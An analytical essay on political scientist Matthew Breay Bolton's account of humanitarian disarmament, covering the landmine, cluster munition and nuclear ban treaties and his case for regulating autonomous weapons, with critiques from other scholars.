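# Matthew Breay Bolton on humanitarian disarmament

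## Who Bolton is and what he means by humanitarian disarmament

Matthew Breay Bolton is a political scientist at Pace University in New York who studies international campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions, nuclear weapons and, more recently, weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. He treats these campaigns as one movement, humanitarian disarmament. People in the field use the term both for the movement and for its aim, which is to ban or limit weapons in order to prevent and repair harm to people and the environment. Bolton has worked in most of the campaigns he describes.

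### Research and campaigning

Bolton came to disarmament through mine clearance. According to ICRAC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, he worked as an aid worker and journalist, and his doctorate at the London School of Economics dealt with the politics of foreign aid for demining in Afghanistan, Bosnia and Sudan. He also wrote a book on the subject, *Foreign Aid and Landmine Clearance* (2010). A researcher on clearance sees weapons years after a war, in fields that people cannot safely farm, and Bolton's later writing keeps that point of view. Pace University's profile *Matthew Bolton* lists further fieldwork on clearance in Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam, followed by fieldwork among communities affected by nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, Kiribati and other parts of the Pacific.

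Bolton drew on his experience of aid work, diplomacy and academic life in *Political Minefields: The Struggle against Automated Violence* (2020). He looks at weapons in terms of human security, the safety of individual people, which he considers a broader standard than national security. The book also covers drones and what he calls the "depersonalization of killing", the concern that later led him to autonomous weapons.

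Alongside his research, Bolton has done advocacy with Article 36, a British organisation that works on the harm weapons cause, and served as membership secretary of ICRAC, a group of academics who want limits on military robots. Since 2014 he has worked at the United Nations for the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. He now co-directs Pace's International Disarmament Institute, whose purpose, he told Pace University's *The Professor Is in* (2021), is to feed research and ideas into policy debates.

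Bolton therefore writes as a participant, or a "participant observer", as a biography from the Parliament of the World's Religions, an interfaith organisation, calls him. For some purposes this makes his evidence better than an outsider's, because he can report what delegates and campaigners did in meetings that few scholars attended, and he has spoken to people who live with the weapons' remains. It is a handicap when he judges how much the campaigns mattered, because someone who spent years on a treaty may see the effort that went into it more clearly than the circumstances that made governments willing to sign. His explanations need checking against the work of scholars less involved in the campaigns, such as the political scientist Jennifer Erickson, who gives the end of the Cold War a large role in *Changing History?*. Bolton has also published doubters. Some contributors to *Global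 Activism and Humanitarian Disarmament* (2020), which he edited with Sarah Njeri and Taylor Benjamin-Britton, worry that the whole approach is "piecemeal and depoliticizing".

### Arms control and humanitarian disarmament

Arms control means agreements between states to limit weapons, chiefly to keep their relations stable. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union set its agenda. According to Erickson, they used it to manage the risk of nuclear war through agreements that slowed down decisions, improved communication and gave each adversary some assurance about the other.

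The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact concluded in 1990, applied similar reasoning to ordinary weapons. Both alliances accepted the same ceilings on tanks (20,000 each), artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, so that neither could mass the forces for a surprise attack. The negotiators were worried about how many tanks the other alliance had and did not consider the tank itself an unacceptable weapon.

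Bolton first distinguishes humanitarian disarmament from arms control by whom an agreement is meant to protect. Arms control is meant to protect the state, and ordinary people benefit because their state is less likely to go to war. Humanitarian disarmament is meant to protect the person who might step on a mine, including someone across the border or born after the war. The negotiators also differ. Arms control talks must include rivals with large arsenals, since a limit on tanks is pointless if the states that own them don't take part. Humanitarian disarmament relies on small states and on middle powers, the medium-sized, mostly wealthy states such as Norway that have diplomatic influence but little military power. These states work with aid agencies, campaigning groups and survivors, and will go ahead without the great powers if they have to.

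The two groups also judge success differently. Arms controllers want a balance that both parties trust, while campaigners count casualties prevented, stocks destroyed, land cleared and survivors helped. In *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic reports that 94 members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines and that 32 have finished clearing their land. A strategist could not use either figure to judge whether two rivals had become less likely to fight.

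Not every outright ban on a weapon counts as humanitarian disarmament. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch and Harvard who took part in the cluster munition negotiations, sorted weapons treaties by purpose in *Ending Civilian Suffering* (2013). The conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) forbid whole classes of weapon, but she calls them "security disarmament" because the governments that made them mainly wanted to remove a threat to their states. She concedes that the categories are not always distinct and that a security treaty can save civilian lives.

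### How the Mine Ban Treaty came about

The treaty banning anti-personnel mines set the pattern for humanitarian disarmament, and it grew out of a failure in another forum. These mines explode when a person steps on or comes near them, and they keep doing so for years after the fighting ends. The International Committee of the Red Cross gathered experts on the problem in 1973. Sweden and other small states wanted prohibitions, but according to Erickson they could not win wide support against the superpowers, who blamed the harm on irresponsible use by less-developed armies and guerrillas.

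The result was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980. The CCW is a framework treaty with general rules and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. It now has 128 parties, which meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Docherty calls it a "hybrid" because its members openly try to balance military and humanitarian considerations. The original protocol on mines prohibited their indiscriminate use and restricted laying them in populated areas.

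In 1992 a group of humanitarian organisations formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. CCW members reopened the mines protocol and in May 1996 agreed on amendments that fell well short of a ban. The new text set different rules for "dumb" mines and "smart" mines, which destroy or disable themselves after a time, and it left smart mines lawful. Some progress by consensus was possible. In 1995 CCW members had banned blinding laser weapons after the United States dropped its opposition, but the United States still saw military value in mines.

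Canada then invited the states that wanted a ban to negotiate outside the UN framework. A core group of eight small states worked with the campaign and the Red Cross, and the rules removed the veto by allowing a two-thirds majority to decide if consensus failed. The United States would have preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating body in Geneva, where it had more control over the outcome. It also asked for exceptions to suit its security interests, but the organisers refused. The negotiators adopted the Mine Ban Treaty, also known as the Ottawa Convention, in September 1997, and 122 states signed it that December. The treaty forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines and obliges them to destroy their stocks and clear mined land.

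Erickson does not doubt the campaigners' skill, but she argues that their opening came from the confusion of the early 1990s, when no one was sure what the main threat was or who would lead. She adds that mines had little strategic value, so the larger opponents had little reason to obstruct the process. Bolton's framework has to account for both conditions when he applies it to weapons that armies value more.

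The movement is usually credited with three later treaties as well. In 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small explosives over an area. In 2013, the UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, which forbids states to export arms they know would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes, but does not ban any weapon. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons followed in 2017, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

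### A movement or an approach

Bolton's definition appears in the opening chapter of *Global Activism and Humanitarian Disarmament*. In *Humanitarian Disarmament Movement*, Bolton, Njeri and Benjamin-Britton (2019) describe the movement as "a loose coalition of small and medium-sized states, humanitarian agencies, and advocacy groups", and also as a transnational advocacy network and a community of practice. The definition is joint, and the published chapter lists Benjamin-Britton as first author.

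"Loose coalition" means that the members cooperate without a common command and may disagree about much else. "Advocacy network" is a political science term, popularized by Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink in the 1990s, for groups in different countries that share values and constantly exchange information. A community of practice is a set of people who learn a craft by doing it together. The craft includes documenting injuries, drafting treaty text and bringing survivors to conferences, and people who learned it working on landmines can use it on cluster munitions. Membership is somewhat vague. The chapter includes states as members, while the description of the whole book refers to "diplomats". A sympathetic official can belong to a community of practice even when their government is lukewarm.

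Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic defines humanitarian disarmament as an approach to governing weapons, regardless of who takes it. The approach aims to reduce the human suffering and environmental harm that arms inflict, through a process that should be collaborative and include the people affected. The clinic distinguishes preventive provisions, which stop future harm, for instance by banning use and production, from remedial provisions, which deal with existing harm through duties to help victims and clean up contaminated land.

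The two definitions mostly cover the same treaties but have different uses. Bolton's suits a social scientist because it directs attention to who took part, what they learned and how they moved from one weapon to the next. It also covers campaigns that have not yet produced a treaty, so the chapter could include autonomous weapons, which the "New Disarmers" (the chapter's term) were targeting. But the definition provides no test for the treaties themselves. If a treaty counts as humanitarian because the movement wanted it, the movement's record will always look humanitarian.

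A lawyer can use the clinic's definition to check the purpose, process and provisions of any agreement, including one with no campaign behind it. The check can give mixed results. The blinding laser protocol, for example, is preventive, but governments negotiated it in the ordinary way and it protects mainly soldiers. In *The Relationship between Humanitarian Disarmament and General and Complete Disarmament*, a chapter in Bolton's volume, Plesch and Miletic (2019) include blinding lasers among the weapons that humanitarian disarmament currently covers, whereas Docherty treats the whole CCW as a hybrid.

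The test has also become easier to pass. In 2013 Docherty required absolute bans, remedial duties and cooperation between members in carrying out the treaty. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales, would probably not have qualified. Ten years later Docherty, Pytlak and colleagues (2023), in *Humanitarian Disarmament*, wrote of "prohibitions and restrictions" and accepted political commitments and national laws as well as treaties. The clinic's 2026 list accordingly includes the arms trade and a non-binding declaration on bombing in towns and cities. The approach seems to have broadened to fit what the movement was doing, which is a point in favour of Bolton's way of defining it.

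The two definitions also lead to different views of setbacks. When five European states left the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026, the coalition lost members, so by Bolton's definition humanitarian disarmament itself shrank. By the clinic's definition, the treaty was as humanitarian in purpose and content as before, but it bound fewer states. Neither Bolton nor the clinic is neutral. The clinic wrote its guide to help campaigners, after interviewing fourteen of them.

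### Who used the idea before Bolton

Bolton did not invent the approach or its name. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held a discussion for its twentieth anniversary and published it as *Disarmament as Humanitarian Action* (2001). For several years, the Conference on Disarmament had been unable even to agree on a programme of work. One explanation in the introduction was that governments and civil society had lost sight of what weapons do to people. UNIDIR then built a research project around the phrase. In the foreword to the project's first book, *Alternative Approaches in Multilateral Decision Making* (2005), the Norwegian state secretary Vidar Helgesen wrote that disarmament problems are "at root, human security issues". A second volume followed in 2006.

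By February 2010, Norway's government was using the term in its official policy. In *Disarmament*, a speech he gave in Oslo as foreign minister, Støre (2010) cited a platform in which the government promised "further efforts of humanitarian disarmament" on landmines, cluster munitions and armed violence. The same platform listed nuclear weapons separately, as an issue to pursue with NATO allies. Støre wanted to apply lessons from the humanitarian treaties to nuclear diplomacy, but he also defended NATO's collective defence and described disarmament as a tool for national as well as human security. Bolton uses the term more broadly than the Norwegian government did then, because he includes the nuclear ban in the movement.

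Docherty's article, in a journal volume dated 2010, gave the term "humanitarian disarmament" a legal definition. Human Rights Watch convened the first annual humanitarian disarmament forum in 2012, according to a Harvard Law School timeline. Bolton and his co-authors cite both Docherty and UNIDIR's 2006 volume. Their contribution was to study the people behind the term as a political movement.

Scholars disagree about how old the idea is. Dunworth (2020), a legal historian of disarmament, traces it through the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 and the League of Nations. She rejects what she calls the "big bang" theory, in which a humanitarian approach suddenly appeared with the landmine treaty and replaced a state-centred one. Plesch and Miletic point out that the slaughter of the world wars produced humanitarian campaigns for general disarmament, which demanded much more than removing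 a few especially cruel weapons.

Docherty's article contains a partial reply. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned small explosive bullets because of the suffering they caused wounded soldiers. The treaties since 1997 chiefly concern civilians, and they add duties to repair the damage. These differences show that the treaties contain something new, though not a new moral idea. Bolton and his co-authors need to show only that the treaties are new in some way, since they date the movement's successes to the past two decades and acknowledge that people limited weapons on humanitarian grounds long before.

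Dunworth also argues that the story of a fresh start in 1997 helps to present humanitarian disarmament as morally superior and free of politics, and that it may drown out more radical proposals for change. This objection is harder to answer by citing dates than her other one.

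## How coalitions without military power obtain weapons bans

Bolton explains the humanitarian disarmament movement's treaties as the result of lobbying, money and publicity. *The Role of Middle Power-NGO Coalitions in Global Policy* (Bolton and Nash, 2010) bases this explanation on the campaign against cluster munitions. Thomas Nash had coordinated the main campaign group, the Cluster Munition Coalition, so the article is an insider's account of a success.

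### What states and campaign groups contribute

The article starts from a division of labour between middle powers and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The states represent the coalition's interests in negotiations, lend diplomatic support and pay for much of the work. The NGOs do research where the weapons were used, supply technical expertise, lobby governments, mobilise public opinion and attract press coverage. They need each other because campaigners cannot sign a treaty and a Norwegian diplomat, for example, cannot easily run a newspaper campaign against an allied government.

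Even together, the partners have too little military or economic power to force anyone to agree. Bolton and Nash name four methods that improve their chances. The coalition reframes the debate so that governments talk about injured farmers and children instead of military usefulness. It gathers and publishes credible data. It shifts the burden of proof, so that a government must show that the weapon it wants to keep is acceptable, rather than critics having to prove case by case that it is not. Finally, it lobbies officials in private while putting pressure on them through the media. These methods support one another. A defence ministry can ignore a demand for proof until someone publishes figures that contradict its own, and private talks go better when a minister expects questions in parliament.

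Bolton and Nash also set conditions for the coalition. States and NGOs should have links at every level, from officials to parliamentarians and ministers. The NGOs should present a united front and keep some independence from their funders, including governments. People harmed by the weapon should drive the campaign.

That last condition is awkward because the states that lead a coalition are often its donors too. Norway led the cluster munitions talks and also paid for the UN's history of them, Borrie's *Unacceptable Harm* (2009). John Borrie, a former New Zealand diplomat who calls himself a "relative insider", drew on more than 90 interviews and found that Norway's representatives sincerely wanted independent findings. He adds that research paid for by Norway and other governments helped to reframe the debate. The researchers may well have been free to reach their own conclusions, but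 Norway had good reason to expect the findings to help its case.

Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, reviews campaigns from landmines to nuclear weapons and draws up a similar list that includes partnerships, resources and the chance to reframe an issue. He adds high uncertainty about policy. Campaigners can exploit this uncertainty but seldom create it. Erickson gives it a similar role in her account of the landmine ban.

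### The cluster munitions ban, 2006 to 2008

Cluster munitions scatter small explosives called submunitions. Some fail to explode and lie in fields and gardens, where they act much like landmines. CCW members had discussed the problem for years when Israel fired large numbers of them into southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006. The UN estimated that up to a million submunitions lay unexploded there after the ceasefire. That November, CCW members could not agree to negotiate a ban, and Norway announced it would start talks outside the convention with any willing state.

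Britain called the initiative "foolhardy". Britain owned several types of cluster munition and had used them in Iraq in 2003, and its main ally, the United States, wanted to keep discussion of them within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

Norway held its first conference in Oslo in February 2007. There 46 states, including Britain, promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 against cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". This wording reframed the issue, and its vagueness helped because a government could endorse the promise while believing that its own modern weapons did no unacceptable harm. The government then had to defend that belief at further conferences in Lima, Belgrade, Vienna, Wellington and Dublin.

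Britain relied on a distinction between "dumb" and "smart" weapons, much as CCW members had with mines in 1996. In March 2007 it withdrew its dumb cluster munitions and kept two other types. One was an artillery shell filled with M85 submunitions, which were supposed to destroy themselves if they did not explode on impact. The other was a helicopter rocket with nine submunitions, which the government argued were too few to make it a cluster munition.

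The M85 had a good reputation, with a failure rate of about one per cent in trials. In December 2007 the clearance organisation Norwegian People's Aid published a study of how the M85 had performed in Lebanon. Its authors included Colin King, a former British Army bomb disposal officer, and Ove Dullum of Norway's defence research institute. From what they found on the ground, they estimated that about ten per cent of the M85s had failed. Their expertise made the study hard for Britain to dismiss, and the result undermined Britain's main argument for keeping the shell.

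By May 2008 the Cluster Munition Coalition had grown to more than two hundred organisations in fifty countries, according to The World Today's *Cluster Munitions* (2008). Survivors spoke for themselves at the conferences, many as "Ban Advocates" with the charity Handicap International. Borrie met a Serbian survivor, Slađan Vučković, at the Belgrade meeting and later interviewed him and his father.

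In Britain, retired generals wrote to *The Times* in support of a ban as the final conference opened in Dublin that May. On 28 May, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions. The conference adopted the treaty two days later.

The coalition used all four methods in this case, but Britain also got Article 21 of the treaty in return, which allows members to take part in military operations with states outside the treaty, even if those states might use cluster munitions. Without that article, Britain would have had trouble fighting alongside the United States, which was not going to join. Giving up cluster munitions was also not a very large sacrifice for a country with a modern air force and nuclear weapons. The coalition changed the mind of a government that was taking part in the talks, had to answer to critics at home and could keep its alliance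 intact.

### The burden of proof in Article 2(2)(c)

The treaty's definition of a cluster munition puts the shifted burden of proof into law. Article 2 covers every conventional munition that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, then lists exceptions. The organisers left the third exception, point (c), blank in the draft for the Wellington conference in February 2008. Any state that wanted to keep a weapon had to propose wording for that exception and give reasons for it.

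The final text of Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition only if it meets all five of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, which makes it harmless if self-destruction fails.

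France's F.1 "Ogre" artillery shell shows how strict this is. According to Borrie, it held 63 submunitions weighing 244 grams each. Britain would have called them smart because they had self-destruct devices, but the shell held seven times the number allowed, and each submunition had about a sixteenth of the required weight. France withdrew the shell from service in connection with signing the treaty. Britain's helicopter rocket met the limit on number, with nine submunitions, but failed because they were too light and could not detect a target.

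The list sets no maximum failure rate. Some governments had wanted to exempt any weapon that failed less often than a set rate, such as 1%. The M85 study made that exemption hard to defend because it suggested that a failure rate measured in tests could be wrong by a factor of ten in war.

The conditions, however, closely fit weapons that some European armies already had. Germany's SMArt 155 shell, for example, carries two submunitions that use sensors to search for armoured vehicles. States with expensive technology could therefore meet the burden of proof, while those with older and cheaper stocks had to destroy them or stay outside the treaty.

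### Changing what nuclear weapons mean

The nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks on banning nuclear weapons, so campaigners could not press them for proof as they had pressed Britain. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) relied much more on reframing, and it took ideas for doing this from academic theory. Bolton and Elizabeth Minor, who both took part in the campaign, describe this borrowing in *The Discursive Turn Arrives in Turtle Bay* (2016). Turtle Bay is the part of New York where the UN has its headquarters.

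The theories hold that power depends partly on language. On this view, the value of a nuclear weapon is only partly military. Officials help maintain that value when they talk of "deterrence" and "stability" and decide who counts as an expert. If people come to see the same weapon as a device for burning and poisoning civilians, it brings its owners less prestige and becomes embarrassing to defend. In an article that the International Disarmament Institute's *Analysis of ICAN's Nobel Peace Prize-Winning Advocacy Campaign* quotes, Bolton, Minor and ICAN's then director Beatrice Fihn wrote that they wanted to turn nuclear weapons from status symbols into "outdated, dangerous machines".

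Bolton developed the theory further in a 2018 essay for E-International Relations, an academic website. He drew on the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who argued that nothing is dirty in itself and that people call a thing dirty when it does not fit their way of classifying the world. Bolton thinks nuclear weapons are a misfit of this kind. States justify their use of force by saying that they follow rules that forbid indiscriminate attacks and unnecessary suffering. A taboo on using nuclear weapons has grown up, yet nine states keep them. According to Bolton, officials cope with the contradiction by letting the stigma fall on survivors, whom diplomats treat as objects of pity, and on "rogue" states that try to get the bomb, while the existing arsenals pass as safe in the right hands.

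ICAN tried to turn the stigma back on nuclear weapons and those who defend them. At conferences in Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna in 2013 and 2014, it helped governments without nuclear weapons publicise evidence from scientists, aid agencies and survivors. It complained when panels left out women, survivors or people from the global South. When officials spoke of responsible ownership, campaigners cited the record of accidents and said there were no safe hands for nuclear weapons. They called states that rely on American nuclear protection "weasels" so often that Bolton heard diplomats from those states use the name themselves.

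The campaign wanted to show that nuclear weapons are nothing special but also exceptionally bad. One campaigner reconciled these claims by calling the weapons "not a magic Other, but a really bad Other". Bolton sees a risk that people who believe in supreme evil will attribute it to an enemy and then justify sanctions or invasion, citing Iraq. He thinks campaigners can avoid this by being open about constructing a stigma. Calling diplomats weasels seems unlikely to help, since Bolton himself points out that the word is "literally inhuman". Bolton and Minor also worry that ICAN may have weakened the theories' criticism by adapting them for UN meetings.

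Bolton's dislike of coercion also helps to explain why he and ICAN expected the treaty to work through norms rather than enforcement. Norms are shared standards of conduct, and a government that ignores them loses standing.

The obvious objection is that no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so it binds only states without nuclear weapons. The treaty had 75 members and 26 further signatories when its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reported that all nine nuclear-armed states, the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia were absent.

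ICAN replies that the treaty can make nuclear weapons less acceptable before the states that have them sign it. Bolton sees signs of this in how those states and their allies reacted. They boycotted meetings, and the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, protested outside the negotiating room, which Bolton takes as evidence of anxiety. But a government might protest because a treaty shames it or because it thinks the treaty will weaken its alliances, and an observer at the UN would have trouble telling which. The theory is also very hard to refute if anger and compliance both count as success.

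A better test is what the nuclear-armed states do with their arsenals, and so far the results are poor. In its closing declaration, the review conference attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" but also expressed alarm that states were relying more on deterrence and modernising their weapons (Jiji Press, 2026, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*). Norms can take decades to form, so nine years of disappointment do not disprove the theory. But the cluster munitions ban lends it only limited support, because Britain changed its position while taking part in the talks.

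### Duties to repair the damage

The campaign also answers that part of the treaty can work without the nuclear-armed states. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic makes this point in *Victim Assistance and Environmental Remediation* about the treaty's remedial duties, which Bolton calls "positive obligations".

The Mine Ban Treaty was the first disarmament treaty with a provision on helping victims, and *The origins and influence of victim assistance* credits survivors and civil society with getting that provision adopted. The treaty asked states "in a position to do so" to help. The Convention on Cluster Munitions was more demanding. It made the state where victims live responsible for helping them, and it counted their families and communities as victims too.

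When the nuclear talks began in March 2017, Bolton and Docherty spoke on a panel at the UN in favour of similar duties. Campaigners argued that the new treaty should not fall behind other recent weapons bans, according to a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law and policy blog. The draft of 22 May 2017 disappointed the campaigners. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (2017) objected that Article 6 gave affected states rights without clear duties. The clinic wanted those states to have the main responsibility for cleaning up, with other members obliged to help them.

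The final treaty follows this plan. Article 6 requires each member to assist people under its jurisdiction who have suffered from nuclear use or testing, and to take steps to clean up contaminated areas. Article 7 requires members to help if they can. The ICRC's *Victim assistance and environmental remediation obligations* notes that no earlier multilateral treaty on weapons of mass destruction imposed such duties.

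In *Humanitarian and Environmental Action to Address Nuclear Harm*, Bolton (2017) described the damage from nuclear weapons that still needed repair. More than 164,000 survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings were still living in Japan. The Soviet Union had exploded 456 nuclear devices at the Semipalatinsk site in Kazakhstan. An American test in 1954 had contaminated Rongelap Atoll in the Marshall Islands, and only a quarter of the atoll had since become safe to live in. Bolton also quoted an estimate by International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) that atmospheric tests would eventually kill about 2.4 million people.

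He wanted governments to apply what they had learned from landmines and cluster munitions by assessing needs, involving survivors at every stage, making national plans and perhaps setting up a voluntary trust fund. He admitted that the treaty does not explicitly cover every kind of nuclear harm. Its duties concern use and testing, for instance, while his paper also describes damage from uranium mining and accidents with bombs.

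These duties fall mostly on the states that suffered the harm. This is the main complaint about them, and Anna Hood (2023) sums it up in the title of her article, *You were bombed and now you have to pay for it*. Kazakhstan has joined the treaty and must help people injured by Soviet tests, while Russia has not joined and has no obligations under it. Article 7 gives any member that has used or tested nuclear weapons a responsibility to assist, but no such state has joined.

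A campaign briefing, *FAQ Articles 6 and 7* (2023), replies that an affected state does not accept blame or liability by taking on these duties, and that other states or donors can pay for the work. This is a reasonable answer about legal responsibility, and it makes sense for Kazakhstan to run its own health services. But if the money comes from donors who may refuse, the survivors still have no claim on the government that harmed them.

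Bolton shares some of this unease. Writing with Emily Welty in 2024, he asked whether remedial duties give survivors justice or only charity. Survivors might get the same hospital either way, but a charitable donor decides how much to give and when to stop, whereas justice would give survivors a right to help and would usually require those responsible to admit what they did.

IPPNW (2026) has proposed measures that lean towards justice. It wants survivors recognised "not as recipients of charity but as rights-holders", and it recommends an irrebuttable presumption of causation, under which a person who had been exposed to a test and had a recognised illness would not have to prove that the test caused it. This would again shift the burden of proof, here to benefit individual patients.

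Progress under the treaty has been slow. At a members' meeting in late 2023, Kazakhstan and New Zealand submitted first assessments of the harm and plans to address it, but most affected communities have received inadequate support, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to assist victims and remediate affected territory*. Kiribati and Kazakhstan had proposed an international trust fund in 2022 (UN News, 2025). The review conference that ended on 4 December 2026 agreed to create a mechanism to help victims but postponed the decision on the fund, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Until members agree on how to fund it, help for survivors in Kiribati will depend largely on what other governments choose to give.

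## Bolton's case against autonomous weapons, and whether the landmine model fits them

Campaigners won the bans on landmines and cluster munitions after these weapons had maimed large numbers of people. Bolton wants governments to act earlier on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack their own targets. His argument begins by comparing them to landmines, so much of its strength depends on how alike the two are.

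### Killing in response to a signal

In *Ban autonomous armed robots*, published in March 2012, Bolton, Nash and Moyes compared autonomous weapons to landmines. Nash had written with Bolton about the cluster munitions ban, and Richard Moyes was Nash's colleague at Article 36. The three began by observing that governments do not accept every weapon. Most have renounced biological and chemical weapons, and many have given up anti-personnel mines, partly because of the suffering they cause and partly because the victim sets them off. Nobody checks who is coming, so an army can rarely use such a weapon in a way that spares civilians.

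The three authors admitted that a link between mines and robots "may seem stretched", but argued that both respond to a signal with force. A mine responds to the pressure of a foot, and a robot might respond to a shape on an infrared sensor. They wrote that "it is killing by machine" however complex the device is.

They wanted a red line at fully autonomous targeting, even by simple devices such as anti-vehicle mines, which are still legal. They did not object to robots in war as such, and thought that robots would inevitably play a larger role. They accepted that missile defence might need to be considered separately.

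The call includes two claims that are easily confused. The first is that automatic weapons cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians, which better engineering might one day change. The second is that people should make decisions to kill, even if they sometimes make them badly. That objection would apply however accurate the weapons became.

Bolton pursued the argument through ICRAC, which academics including Noel Sharkey and Peter Asaro founded in 2009. Frank Sauer, a political scientist at Bundeswehr University Munich and a member of ICRAC, notes in *Stepping back from the brink* that the group went on to co-found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition seeking a treaty. Bolton and a co-author later studied ICRAC and concluded that its scholars had persuaded diplomats to take up their concerns, but that the effort had turned a loose academic collective into a more conventional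 campaign organisation.

He also put the argument in historical context, first in a 2015 article, *From Minefields to Minespace*, and then in *Political Minefields*. Writing about the book for ICRAC, he described landmines, cluster munitions, armed drones and autonomous weapons as part of one long effort to kill from a distance and avoid responsibility for it. Planners repeatedly hoped to replace soldiers with machines, but people behaved in ways the designers had not foreseen. During the Vietnam War, for example, American aircraft dropped sensors onto jungle trails to detect communist troops. The troops sent animals down the trails, left bags of urine next to the "people sniffers" and played tapes of vehicle noise near the microphones, so computers directed bombers to places where there were no guerrillas.

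The story is good evidence that an enemy will look for ways to fool an automated weapon. Sauer, who is friendlier to some uses of automation, gives a modern example in *An Ethical Mine Field?* (2024), where he warns that small changes to input data can mislead computer vision. Bolton's broader claim, that automated warfare never delivers what its planners expect, is less well supported. Sauer also recounts that Russian anti-tank mines played a crucial part in stopping Ukraine's 2023 counter-offensive, which is what the Russian army wanted from them, even though they did not win the war. This does not undermine Bolton's main humanitarian point, because children in Afghanistan still step on mines decades after soldiers laid them, whether or not the mines were useful at the time.

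### How far the comparison holds

A tripwire mine is either off or on. Sauer does not count it as autonomous because it does not select targets, which is also why it endangers civilians. An autonomous drone does select targets, for instance by comparing its camera images with a stored description, and it endangers civilians if it selects badly. Better sensors could reduce that danger, so an argument that worked against mines may not work against drones for long.

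Bolton, Nash and Moyes could reply that they were comparing the absence of a human decision when the weapon fires. Landmines and autonomous weapons do share that feature, but so do weapons that few people want to ban, such as the Patriot air defence system, which has had autonomous functions for decades and can save lives. "Response to a signal" identifies a moral worry, but negotiators would need other criteria too, perhaps about the kind of target and how long the weapon stays active.

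Anti-vehicle mines are a harder case for the 2012 call because they do select targets. Germany's PARM, a Cold War design, sits beside a route and fires an armour-piercing charge at a tank's flank. Its trigger is a thin fibre-optic cable that a car can cross safely but a tank squeezes hard enough to set off the weapon. Sauer thinks a heavy lorry with a pebble stuck in its tyre might also set it off.

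Sauer then imagines a successor with a thermal camera, a microphone and image-recognition software. It would fire only at an object that weighed as much as a tank and looked, sounded and gave off heat like a Russian T-72, and its owners could switch it off remotely. Both mines cross the red line that Bolton and his co-authors drew. Sauer considers the new one clearly better, since it would be less likely to hit a civilian and easier to clear after the war. He concedes that somebody would have to choose an acceptable error rate, such as one in a million or one in ten million, and decide what the mine should do if it lost its communications link. But if a treaty outlawed the newer mine for its software and still allowed the older one, armies would keep the one more dangerous to lorry drivers.

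The humanitarian movement has accepted similar reasoning before. Article 2(2)(c) of the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a weapon only if, among other conditions, each submunition can detect and engage a single target. The treaty therefore treated a weapon's ability to find its own target as a reason to permit it. Four years later Nash, who had coordinated the campaign for that treaty, was calling for a ban on weapons with this ability. Perhaps the exemption was accepted only because it was needed to get a treaty. Even so, a ban on autonomous targeting is hard to present as a straightforward continuation of the earlier bans.

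### What Bolton wants a treaty to contain

By 2021 Bolton's demands had become more selective. *Addressing the Threat of Autonomous Weapons* (Bolton, Byrne et al., 2021) called for a legally binding prohibition of "certain" autonomous weapons and a duty to ensure meaningful human control over the use of force. It suggested a new protocol to the CCW as one way to establish these rules. Bolton and his colleagues addressed their appeal to the Alliance for Multilateralism, a group of states that had endorsed voluntary principles on these weapons, and thought the group should turn those principles into firmer commitments.

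Meaningful human control means that a person, not a machine, makes the decisions that matter in each use of force. For Sauer, this requires that the operator be able to foresee what the weapon will do after activation, be able to take back control while it is operating, and therefore be answerable for the result. A treaty based on these requirements could deal with air defence or the German mine more sensibly than a single red line, because governments could forbid weapons that nobody can supervise and set conditions for the rest.

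The 2021 paper calls the duty to keep human control a "positive obligation", a phrase Bolton also uses for remedial duties. At UN consultations in New York in May 2025, he complained that diplomats and campaigners had neglected these remedial duties, although weapons treaties had included them for almost three decades (Bolton, 2025, *Statement on Security in Open informal consultations at UN GA*). He drew on a report that his institute at Pace had just published.

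Bolton conceded that autonomous weapons were not yet in wide use, "and thus there are few who might be considered victims". He wanted to prepare anyway, because some states would probably stay outside a treaty and armed groups might ignore it. He asked who would deal with the pollution if an autonomous weapon sank a ship, and how a civilian disabled by an armed drone would get medical care and see the people responsible prosecuted. He did not offer a draft, but told delegates not to "copy and paste" provisions from other treaties and to check first what existing law on disability, torture and the environment provides.

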